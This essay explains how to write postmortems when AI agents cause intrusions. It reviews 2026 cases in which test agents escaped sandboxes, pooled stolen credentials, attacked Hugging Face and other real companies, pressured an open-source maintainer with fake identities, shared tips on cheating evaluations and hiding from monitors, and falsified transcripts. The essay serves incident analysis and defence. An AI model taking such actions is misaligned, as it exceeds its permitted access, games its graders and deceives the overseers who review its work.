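# How to write a postmortem when the intruder is an AI system

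## What is a postmortem, and who does it assume caused the harm?

A postmortem is a written account of what happened in an incident, why it happened, and what the organisation will change as a result. Software engineers write postmortems after outages, and security teams write similar reports after break-ins. Both practices developed around incidents in which part of a system failed, often because someone made a mistake, or a human attacker broke in deliberately.

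Incidents that fit neither description began in 2026. An AI agent is a model run in a loop with tools so that it can take actions towards a goal. That year, agents entered the systems of real organisations while working on tasks that did not require it. In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took the answers to a test they were sitting. There was no external adversary, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. The forms available for writing up such incidents predate them.

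### The engineering postmortem

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company keeps its large services running, offers a widely used definition of a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the steps people took to mitigate or resolve it, its root causes, and the follow-up actions meant to prevent a repeat. Google's teams usually write one when users see an outage beyond some threshold, a service loses data, an on-call engineer has to step in, a fix takes too long, or monitoring misses a problem and a person has to spot it. They agree on these triggers beforehand so everyone knows when a postmortem is due. Senior engineers then review the draft and check, among other things, whether it examines the root cause in enough depth.

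Medrano Llama (2022) reproduces the beginning of Google's example postmortem. A Shakespeare search service goes down for 66 minutes after the discovery of a new sonnet, losing an estimated 1.21 billion queries but no revenue. The root cause is a cascading failure, brought on by a combination of very heavy load and a resource leak. The entry contains only quantities and mechanisms, and nobody in it wanted the service to fail.

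Etsy, the online marketplace, builds its postmortems around a meeting. After an incident with a surprising outcome, employees put together a timeline, draw lessons from it and recommend changes, according to Etsy's *Blameless problem solving*.

Both companies call their postmortems blameless. The author looks for the conditions that led people to act as they did, and nobody gets punished. Google's authors assume that everyone involved "had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had". The reason for this is mostly practical. John Allspaw, who then ran Etsy's technical operations, treated failure in complex systems as inevitable in an essay he reposted on Kitchen Soap (2013). An organisation can control how much it learns from each failure, and blame reduces the information it receives. *Article by John Allspaw on Blameless Postmortems in Etsy with key takeaway* describes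 the sequence. An engineer does something that contributes to an outage, and managers punish, shame or retrain the engineer. Trust falls, and engineers stop volunteering details. Managers then know less about how the work gets done from day to day, and weaknesses stay hidden until they cause the next outage.

At Etsy, the engineer who made the mistake gives a full account without fear of retribution. *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* says this account covers what the engineer did, what effects followed, and what the engineer expected and assumed at the time. The expectations are the most useful part, because a log will show which command somebody typed, but only the person who typed it can explain why it looked sensible. For the same reason, investigators in this tradition do not stop at "human error" as the explanation. InfoQ treats this as the main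 break with the older habit of shouting at whoever maintained the broken system.

Google credits its postmortem culture with fewer outages but offers no comparison, only an anecdote from 2014 about an engineer whose software release knocked out a critical service for four minutes. The engineer rolled the release back at once, and received two bonuses and the applause of thousands of colleagues. A better argument for the practice is that people hide what will get them punished, which is easy to believe. But that argument only applies when there is a witness who remembers the event and has something to fear.

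### Incident reports and breach notices

Engineers presume that their colleagues acted in good faith, but no one presumes this of an intruder, so security teams work from other guidance. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3). Following a US statute, it defines an incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates, or threatens to violate, law or security policy. That definition doesn't mention an attacker, and an AI agent's unauthorised login would satisfy it. But all seven of the document's examples describe something an attacker does, such as flooding a service with traffic, stealing an administrator's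 credentials or deploying ransomware.

The investigation that Nelson and colleagues recommend is much like a postmortem. Analysts reconstruct the sequence of events, look for underlying or systemic root causes, and try to identify the vulnerabilities and "threat actors" involved. At the end of recovery, the team writes an after-action report on the incident, the response and the lessons.

The readers are different, though, and that affects how people write. Google circulates a postmortem to the widest audience that could learn from it. Nelson and colleagues advise restricting incident records to authorised staff, because the records may describe exploited weaknesses or users who did something improper. They also want investigators to preserve the integrity and provenance of the evidence, and to consider a possible prosecution when deciding what to keep.

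A breach notice is even less like a postmortem. It formally tells affected customers, employees, partners or regulators that something has happened. Nelson and colleagues call this notification and distinguish it from messages between responders, statements to the press, and threat information shared with other organisations. Customers need to know which data got out and whether to change a password, while regulators need enough information to decide whether to open an inquiry. Laws and contracts govern who must receive a notice and how soon, and a cautious lawyer will probably see little reason to add a theory of root causes.

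### How standard records describe an actor

Organisations that want to count incidents or warn each other need the facts in fixed fields. VERIS is a vocabulary for recording incidents, which the telecoms company Verizon uses for its breach statistics. VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014) defines an actor generously, as any entity that causes or contributes to an incident, maliciously or not, intentionally or not. The analyst then picks a category:

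- **External** actors come from outside the organisation and its network of partners. Open Risk Manual's *Threat Actor* gives criminal groups, lone hackers, former employees and governments as examples, and adds Mother Nature and random chance.
- **Internal** actors are the organisation's own people.
- **Partners** are third parties that do business with it, suppliers among them.

An employee who misconfigures an application by mistake does not count as an actor, even if somebody else then breaks in through it.

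VERIS's *Actor Variables* (2014) also has a motive field for each actor, with the question "What motives drove the actor(s) to act?" The possible answers include espionage, ideology, convenience and "Not Applicable (unintentional action)". The field's stated purpose is to help people defend against intelligent threat actors. A separate field records what the actor did, under seven headings listed by Verizon: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental.

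STIX is a machine-readable language that security teams use to exchange warnings, written as "objects" with named properties. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) defines the threat-actor object as covering individuals, groups or organisations "believed to be operating with malicious intent". Among the properties that describe the actor, only a name is compulsory. Optional properties distinguish the actor's *goals*, or what it is trying to do, such as stealing credit card numbers, from its *motivation*, or why it is doing so, such as personal gain. STIX has a separate object for tools, meaning legitimate software that a threat actor may use in an attack.

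### An invented case, and the parts of an agent

Suppose a haulage company writes its own route-planning software. One evening the build, the automatic process that turns source code into a working program, stops with an error. An engineer assigns the repair to an AI agent and goes home.

The agent is built around a **model**, a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers called weights. The **developer** is the organisation that trained the model. Developers save many versions of a model's weights, called **checkpoints**, so one product name may cover several. By itself the model only produces text. The **scaffold** (or harness) is the ordinary software around it that supplies tools, memory, prompts and limits. The **operator** is the organisation running the agent, which here is the haulage company but in other cases is the developer or a testing contractor.

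The model works from two sets of instructions. The **system prompt** gives the standing instructions, in this case to keep builds working and leave the live dispatch system alone. The **task prompt** gives tonight's job, which is to repair the failed build. At each step the model writes out some reasoning, its **chain of thought**, and then a tool call, such as a request to open a file. The scaffold carries out the call and returns the result, and this repeats until the model reports that the job is done or the scaffold stops it. One complete attempt is a **run**, and the **transcript** is the record of its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results. Each run happens inside a **sandbox**, a computing environment meant to keep the agent away from outside systems. The haulage company's sandbox allows some outgoing connections because builds routinely download components.

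The build needs an old version of a mapping library, which the supplier has removed from its public download page. During the run, the agent opens a script that a contractor left behind years ago and finds a password for the supplier's file server. The agent logs in and looks through several folders, one of which holds the supplier's customer list. It finds the library, copies it and completes the build. In its closing message, the agent reports that it has restored a missing component. Two days later, an administrator at the supplier, which is now the **affected organisation**, notices the login.

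### Filling in the forms

Verizon's *This framework ain't big enough for the both of us* advises organisations that use VERIS to model an incident from their own standpoint as the victim. The supplier therefore records the incident, and it might try the following entries.

| Field | Nearest entry | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| VERIS actor | Partner, because the two companies do business | Nobody at the haulage company decided to enter the server, or knew of it |
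| VERIS action | Hacking, with a partner's credential as the way in | Misuse and error have some claim too |
| VERIS motive | Not applicable (unintentional action), or convenience | The login was no slip of the finger, and it is unclear whose convenience it served |
| STIX threat actor | The haulage company, or the agent | Neither shows any malicious intent |
| STIX goals | "Make the build pass" | The engineer set this goal, and it is harmless |
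| STIX motivation | Accidental | The harm was inadvertent, but the agent used the password to get the library |
| STIX tool | The agent | A tool needs a threat actor to use it |

The motive field is the most misleading. "Unintentional" would group this login with emails sent to the wrong address, yet the transcript shows the agent finding a password, working out where it belonged and using it. "Espionage" or "ideology" would wrongly suggest a spy or an activist. "Convenience" is closer, since the login was a short cut, but it doesn't specify whose convenience, and "other" or "unknown" would record almost nothing. STIX is slightly better because its list of motivations includes "accidental", for an actor who causes harm inadvertently, and analysts can write anything in a free-text description. But that value belongs to an object that OASIS defines as an actor believed to have malicious intent.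 Two competent analysts could easily classify this incident differently, and a third searching the database for similar cases would miss both records.

The entries are awkward because no human chose the target. The engineer asked for a repair and named no server. The contractor left a password unsecured, a contributory error of the kind VERIS analysts leave out. The developer's staff have presumably never heard of the supplier. The file server became involved only because the agent opened a particular script.

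If the haulage company stopped looking for an attacker and wrote an engineering postmortem instead, its engineers would find no crash, corrupted file or code that violated its specification. The scaffold executed each tool call correctly. The sandbox allowed the kind of connection its owners had set it up to allow, and the supplier's server accepted a valid password. The model kept producing steps towards a passing build, which is what the company was paying for.

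This incident was partly an ordinary configuration fault. There was a password in a script, the sandbox had too many ways out, and the file server had no second check at login. All of this belongs in the postmortem, and fixing any one of these faults might have stopped this run. But when a badly configured backup job connects to the wrong machine, an investigator can find the line where somebody wrote the wrong address. Here, nobody wrote a line telling the agent to do what it did. Without the password, the agent might have stopped and reported the missing library, or it might have found another way to get it. A list of corrected settings doesn't help an investigator work out which it would have done.

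The supplier also has to notify its customers. It can truthfully tell them that an unauthorised third party gained access to their details, but most will picture a thief planning to sell the list. Their details may instead be in a transcript on the haulage company's systems, and perhaps on the developer's too, depending on how each company stores its records. To find out, the supplier would have to ask which model ran, in whose scaffold, and who kept the transcript, but none of the entries in the table would prompt it to ask.

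## What did the first published accounts of intrusions by AI agents report?

The haulage company's agent logged in to one server once without authorisation. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. That number was published more than six weeks later, after two companies and a team of outside reviewers had worked on the case. After OpenAI disclosed its part, other organisations searched their own records, and eight more cases were known by September.

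All of these cases arose while someone was testing or training a model, rather than while an agent was doing ordinary work for a customer, as in the invented example. This may reflect record-keeping more than where the danger is, since developers and testers keep transcripts and, after July, had a strong reason to go back and read them.

### From a request for help to an attack

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each task hides a piece of data called a flag, and an agent passes by breaking into the target program and retrieving the flag. To see the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it applies to customers' versions. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact one another. But they could install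 software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally and that could reach the internet.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

Agents had used the package store for other purposes before July. According to OpenAI's technical report, this began during training runs in May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some had reached the internet through the store, and by the end of June some had administrator rights over it. On 4 July the volume of their activity brought it down. OpenAI's staff rebuilt Artifactory,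 which incidentally erased the notes, and resumed the cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, although the people leading the response had not understood what the notes meant.

A new message board appeared on the evening of 8 July. The fullest account of it is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. It describes how an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help where other agents could read it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were taking part. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched were taking part, and they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

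On the first evening most of the messages were questions and requests. Later the agents mainly shared ways to cheat, and those with identical tasks formed teams. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents' runs at random and found that 9 of the agents had at some point received work that started with this coordinator.

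Agents got past OpenAI's network controls on 8 and 9 July by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. On 10 July one of the agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials left exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

The intrusion proper ran from 11 to 13 July. Using the exposed credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, agents ran their first command on a production "worker", one of the live machines that process datasets for the site. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access in several clusters, which are groups of machines that a company manages as one. OpenAI gives this final extent:

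- Agents ran code on 41 production workers and had full control of at least one production machine.
- They took production credentials and a limited amount of internal data.
- They downloaded four private code repositories.
- They copied private benchmark data, including a 731 MB file from one user's account.

On 13 July agents also modified a private code repository and proposed a change to the software, but the change never reached a release. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the roughly 700 agents in the attack were the vast majority of those using the board on the afternoon of 11 July, and that about 60% of the messages by then were about the attack.

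One model did most of this, an internal research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. For example, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on an additional worker, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

In a 28 July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had also accessed four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face. They used one account as a relay and staging point and another for storage, and only read the contents of the remaining two. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company. In separate activity that continued until 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's own research infrastructure, though OpenAI found no effect on customer data.

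### Different views of the same five days

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, five days after the first command ran on the company's servers. Its monitoring, which uses language models to sort real alarms from noise, had caught the intrusion. The notice is good on what a victim can observe, such as how the intruder got in, the credentials it took, and the repairs. It also reports that staff found no tampering when they checked published software, and it tells users to replace their access tokens. It contains almost nothing about the intruder. Hugging Face could tell from the pattern of activity that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it didn't know which model, and it reported the intrusion to the police.

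The company's engineers later published a technical timeline. The passages skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* give about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, with roughly two and a half days spent inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. They attribute these actions to "an autonomous AI agent". To Hugging Face, 700 agents sharing credentials and tools looked like one intruder, and only OpenAI's records could show otherwise. Hugging Face's engineers were also partly guessing about why the agent chose their company. In the summary reproduced in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, they write "as far as we were able to infer" before explaining that the agent expected to find material from the benchmark there.

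OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July identified the intruder, which earlier accounts had not done, but later documents corrected or complicated some of its statements. The disclosure described the second model as "pre-release", but a week later OpenAI explained that the model was a research prototype that the company had never meant to release. The disclosure also stated that the models were trying to get the test solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

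The disclosure also credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. This is true only of the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which triggered an alert on 19 July, according to the technical report. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion into its systems and disclosed it publicly three days earlier. OpenAI's investigators connected the two on 20 July.

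The numbers of agents are also uncertain. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some of the activity was missing from their data, and agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. "About 1,200" and "about 700" are therefore best read as rough estimates, whereas the count of 41 workers is a tally of machines on which OpenAI confirmed that code had run.

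OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. On 18 August Fortune (2026) reported that the company had paused AI training for two weeks. SiliconANGLE reported more narrowly that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The narrower account is probably the better one to repeat.

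### One contractor's tests and three developers

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found that in six of them Claude had entered real systems, belonging to three organisations in total.

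All six took place in tests built by Irregular, a company that developers hire to evaluate their models' hacking skills. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a flag. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The test machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies about how they were set up, so the agents could get online without breaking out of the test environment.

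Each of the three incidents involved a different model:

- **Claude Opus 4.7**, in four runs, could not reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised at some point that the company was real, and it did not stop on that account.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for code written in the Python language. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
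- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic tried to notify the organisations on 27 July but at first could reach only two of them, neither of which had noticed anything. The earliest intrusion dated from April, so an affected company could have gone three months or more without knowing, and might never have found out without OpenAI's disclosure.

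Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Its staff found them in August while assembling files for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after failing to find a way to abort its task. Anthropic disclosed this in September in a longer assessment of all four cases. By then it had widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, of which an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

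The total of 481 million runs includes many tests that had nothing to do with hacking, so seven in 481 million is not a useful rate. A useful rate would divide the seven by the number of runs in which a model had been told to attack something, had an open connection and could not finish the job by the intended route.

The September assessment also revises the July account. In it, Anthropic withdrew its earlier confidence about what the models had believed and rated the Mythos 5 case as the most worrying. The July post describes Opus 4.7 extracting credentials and getting into a database. The September summary of the same incident adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, and deletion harms the affected company in a different way from copying.

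Irregular had also tested OpenAI's models. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular had notified it on 29 July of an incident much like the one with Opus 4.7. The name of a fictional target matched a real domain, the test machines had internet access by mistake, and a model exploited the real website, then found and used credentials for operating it. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, and its audit was still under way. OpenAI didn't specify the model, the date of the intrusion or the site in its post.

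Meta followed on 5 August with a less detailed account. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* notes that the company confirmed the incident without identifying the model. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, based on unnamed sources, one of whom said that the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. In the statement carried by The News, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said its model had exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service. A spokesperson for Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed.

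The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a letter dated 7 August with eighteen questions, which are the best guide to what Meta had left out. Among other things, the senator wanted a timeline that included times, the full instructions given to the model, how Meta first detected the activity, and the date it told the affected organisation. Hugging Face and OpenAI had between them published most of the equivalent facts about their incident within weeks.

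The victims of these tests are hard to count because none of the developers names the organisation affected. Anthropic and OpenAI each describe an exercise, from the same contractor, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real one. The two accounts may involve the same company or two different ones, and Meta's case could involve the same company again or another. An outsider adding up the published incidents could therefore count one victim three times.

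### Tests with the internet left on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also arranged for the developers' misuse filters to be off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the simulation. AISI catalogued 19 such actions.

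Seventeen of the actions came from Claude Mythos 5, and the other two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's run counts allow a rough comparison. Nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds, compared with one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The difference is large, but the runs were not independent. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort, and later agents found and used the public messages and reusable accounts it left behind. OpenAI added in a post on 4 August that its model had picked up an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view.

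In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. One recipient was suspicious enough to open the code in an isolated environment.

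AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone being vigilant. Its alarm went off on 28 July because data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Nobody had been watching the evaluation itself. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, three days after the first unsanctioned action.

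### The wiki

Outsiders made the last of these cases public. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on DSEwiki, a German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they found roughly 17,000 posts. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. For about two months, OpenAI's agents had used the site to swap tips on cheating in their evaluations and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When the moderators started deleting pages in June, one agent posted a way round the deletions.

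Anyone may edit the wiki, so this was not a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but a small volunteer site had to clean up after somebody else's experiment. How the incident became public matters more than the harm it did. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses connected with the company, and the researchers inferred that its staff had found out and intervened. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. On 5 September it acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident, and argued that the industry has no standard for doing so.

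### The accounts side by side

The days in the table run from the first known unauthorised access, or the first edit in the case of the wiki, to publication.

| Account | Days to publication | Who detected the activity | Model named? | Prompt given? | Affected organisation named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | 5 | Hugging Face | No, still unknown | No, still unknown | Yes, itself |
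| OpenAI, 21 July | 10 | Hugging Face; OpenAI separately noticed activity in its own systems | One of two | In outline | Yes |
| Anthropic, 30 July | At least 90 for the earliest case | Anthropic, in a retrospective review | Two of three | Paraphrased | No |
| OpenAI, 4 August (Irregular's test) | Date of intrusion not given | Irregular | No | Paraphrased | No |
| AISI, by 4 August | 10 at most | AISI | Yes, both | In outline | GitHub only |
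| Meta's statement of 5 August, in The News | Date of intrusion not given | Not public by 7 August | Only by the press | No | No |
| OpenAI, technical report, 26 August | 46 | As for 21 July | One by name, the prototype by description | In outline | Yes, but one other service appears as "Organization 1" |
| Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | 46 | As for 21 July | One by name, the prototype by description | In outline | Yes |
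| OpenAI's statement on the wiki, 5 September, in Nolan | More than 65 | Moderators removed pages in June; outside researchers identified the agents | Only as OpenAI's agents | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, September (fourth case) | More than 210 | Anthropic, in a wider review | Yes, an early version of Opus 4.6 | Paraphrased | No |

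## Which facts about the model and its set-up should be recorded?

By 24 July, three days after OpenAI's first disclosure, AI executives were publicly pressing the company for more details. One of the questions in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) was "How did it rationalize its behavior?" Investigators need the model's written reasoning to answer that, because Hugging Face's server logs aren't enough. The reasoning is hard to interpret without knowing the model's instructions, the tools it had, and what other agents were telling it.

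### Sorting the causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), published before the incident, is the best guide to what such a record needs. It sorts the causes of incidents involving AI agents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. The approach comes from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from a pilot's slip to the way the airline manages its crews.

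System factors stay the same from one run to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent comes across in a particular job. Cognitive errors, the last link in the chain, are observable flaws in how an agent notices information, understands it, decides what to do and carries it out. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

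For the haulage company's agent, the missing library and the password in the contractor's script are contextual factors. The system prompt protected the company's own dispatch system and didn't mention anyone else's, which is a system factor. The cognitive error is harder to identify. Perhaps the agent took a working password as permission to log in, which would be a failure of understanding. Or perhaps it recognised that the server was off limits and logged in anyway, which would be a failure of decision-making. The same command appears in the log either way. Only the chain of thought could distinguish the two, and it may not reflect how the model arrived at the action.

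Ezell and colleagues match each type of record to the causes it can reveal. A system prompt helps investigators identify system factors, and a user's prompt or a web page the agent read helps them identify contextual ones. Among the activity logs, only the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps help identify system, contextual and cognitive factors alike. Investigators also need system documentation, including the exact model version and a log of recent changes. For each tool, they need to know its version, what it lets the agent do, and how the agent got access to it.

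Their worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and the public advisories describe what happened but not why the model complied. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have distinguished them and followed them anyway. Labelling untrusted text more clearly might help in the first case but would do little in the second.

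*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the records differently, in the order a run produces them. Inputs are everything the agent has before it acts. Execution is the loop of reasoning, tool calls and results. Outputs are the agent's final submission and its grading, including what the grader saw and the rules it applied. This order makes it easy to check whether a file is complete, and it shows that interpreting the execution records can depend on the inputs. An investigator with only the execution records can see an agent fetch an answer from the internet, but can't call it reward hacking without knowing whether the instructions prohibited it.

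Kirgis and colleagues also show how easily flaws in a task can be mistaken for flaws in the agent. They examined a benchmark in which 13 models acted as airline customer-service agents, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. They counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it in all five attempts. Leaving out the flawed tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

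Neither framework covers much about agents that work together. Ezell and colleagues have no entry for how many agents were running or what they wrote to one another. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) fill part of this gap with input from 23 experts. They would also record what an agent reads from and writes to its memory, who delegated work to whom, and the messages between agents. They write about attacks on agents, but suggest that the same description could be used when the agent is the intruder, and cite the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

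### The model and its safeguards

The first field should identify the exact checkpoint, because a product name or even a model family's name is too vague. By 23 July, OpenAI had recorded all work with the research prototype's family as shut down, but its staff then found another checkpoint from the family still in use and shut it down on 29 July. The agents that regained administrator access to Artifactory on 19 July were running yet another internal model. It was related to OpenAI's forthcoming Astra but had its own post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

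A description of the post-training helps an investigator work out whether the behaviour was new. OpenAI's training records make it less likely than the July transcripts alone suggest that the agents invented their message board on the spot. Part of the prototype's training took place while the earlier board and its route to the internet were open. OpenAI's researchers reviewed the model's reasoning in one of the training runs and found that probing of out-of-bounds infrastructure became more common as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed at about the same rate, but the more serious ones, such as those sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply.

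Some of this behavior earned a reward in training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied it, and received full credit. A postmortem that covered only events from 8 July onward would have left all of this out.

The next field lists the safeguards that were off, because customers will want to know whether the version they use could do the same. OpenAI ran the tests without its cybersecurity classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests), its production system prompts, or "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. OpenAI later applied auto-review to some of the runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. This is encouraging, but auto-review was not running during the incident,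 so the agents had no chance to respond to it. They put great effort into getting round a grader they only imagined, and might have tried as hard to get round a real reviewer.

### Scaffold, tools and credentials

OpenAI's most striking evidence concerns the scaffold and the system prompt. After the incident, its researchers built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Research models are normally tested this way with a lightweight, generic system prompt. Using a production scaffold and system prompt instead can reduce the rate more than 100-fold. One passage of OpenAI's report says these came from ChatGPT, while another names Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and puts the rate at less than one per cent of the baseline. The passages may describe two experiments, or one experiment that was mislabelled.

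OpenAI describes the Codex result as preliminary, and gives neither the baseline rate nor the number of runs. The scaffold and the prompt changed together, so we can't tell which of them caused the effect. OpenAI doesn't specify the model either. Wijk and colleagues were told that the research prototype was no longer available even to OpenAI's own researchers, so the result may come from a different model. But an effect a tenth of this size would still justify recording both the scaffold and the prompt. Two companies running the same checkpoint could see very different behaviour, so a postmortem that gave only the model's name would mislead at least one of them.

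The record should cover what each tool was for and what it could actually do. OpenAI's test environment could include a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages, depending on the workload. Artifactory was there for the packages, and nobody at OpenAI had intended it as a place to leave notes. The record should also cover what the model was told about its network access and what access it actually had. In the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but the test machines were online. A record with only the prompt or only the network settings would hide the mismatch that made those incidents possible.

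The postmortem should record where each credential came from. Ezell and colleagues suggest noting whether the user or developer supplied it, the agent created its own account, or the tool needed no login. The Hugging Face incident adds credentials that agents found and credentials that they took. In May, agents built their first message board with a shared Artifactory credential that OpenAI had issued, without exploiting any flaw. Agents found the 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and later took others from Hugging Face's production systems. The fix depends on the source. OpenAI can issue narrower credentials, Hugging Face's users can revoke the ones they exposed, and Hugging Face can change what its workers are able to read.

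### The task and the budget

The task prompt shows what the agent was supposed to do and forbidden to do. The agents in ExploitGym broke a rule they had been given. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that an agent should use only one specified vulnerability, and told it that it would fail if it got the flag any other way.

The exact wording of the prompt's warning matters because it may have contributed to the agents' mistake about how they would be scored. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had never set up such a check, and an agent that submitted its flag would have passed. The agents therefore attacked Hugging Face largely to find out about a grader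 that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues trace the mistake to the agents' reading of the research paper on ExploitGym, but a reader would need to see the warning to judge whether it contributed too, and how much. For the same reason, the record should include how the run was really scored.

The postmortem should also record whether anyone had ever completed the task. The 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. If OpenAI's 93% counts distinct tasks, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, are impossible to exploit in the intended way. That is more than the 198 unsolved tasks, so either the estimate is too high or models have been getting some of the flags by other routes.

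The reasoning budget is the amount of text a model may generate while it works, measured in word fragments called tokens. OpenAI gave its agents a range of budgets, some far larger than its customers can use, and found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to take part in the message board. Longer reasoning may itself make a model more likely to misbehave, but a long run also gives an agent more time to come across the board, and an agent with an impossible task has more reason to use up its budget. The budget is worth recording whichever explanation is right, since an operator can cap it without knowing the cause.

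### The other agents

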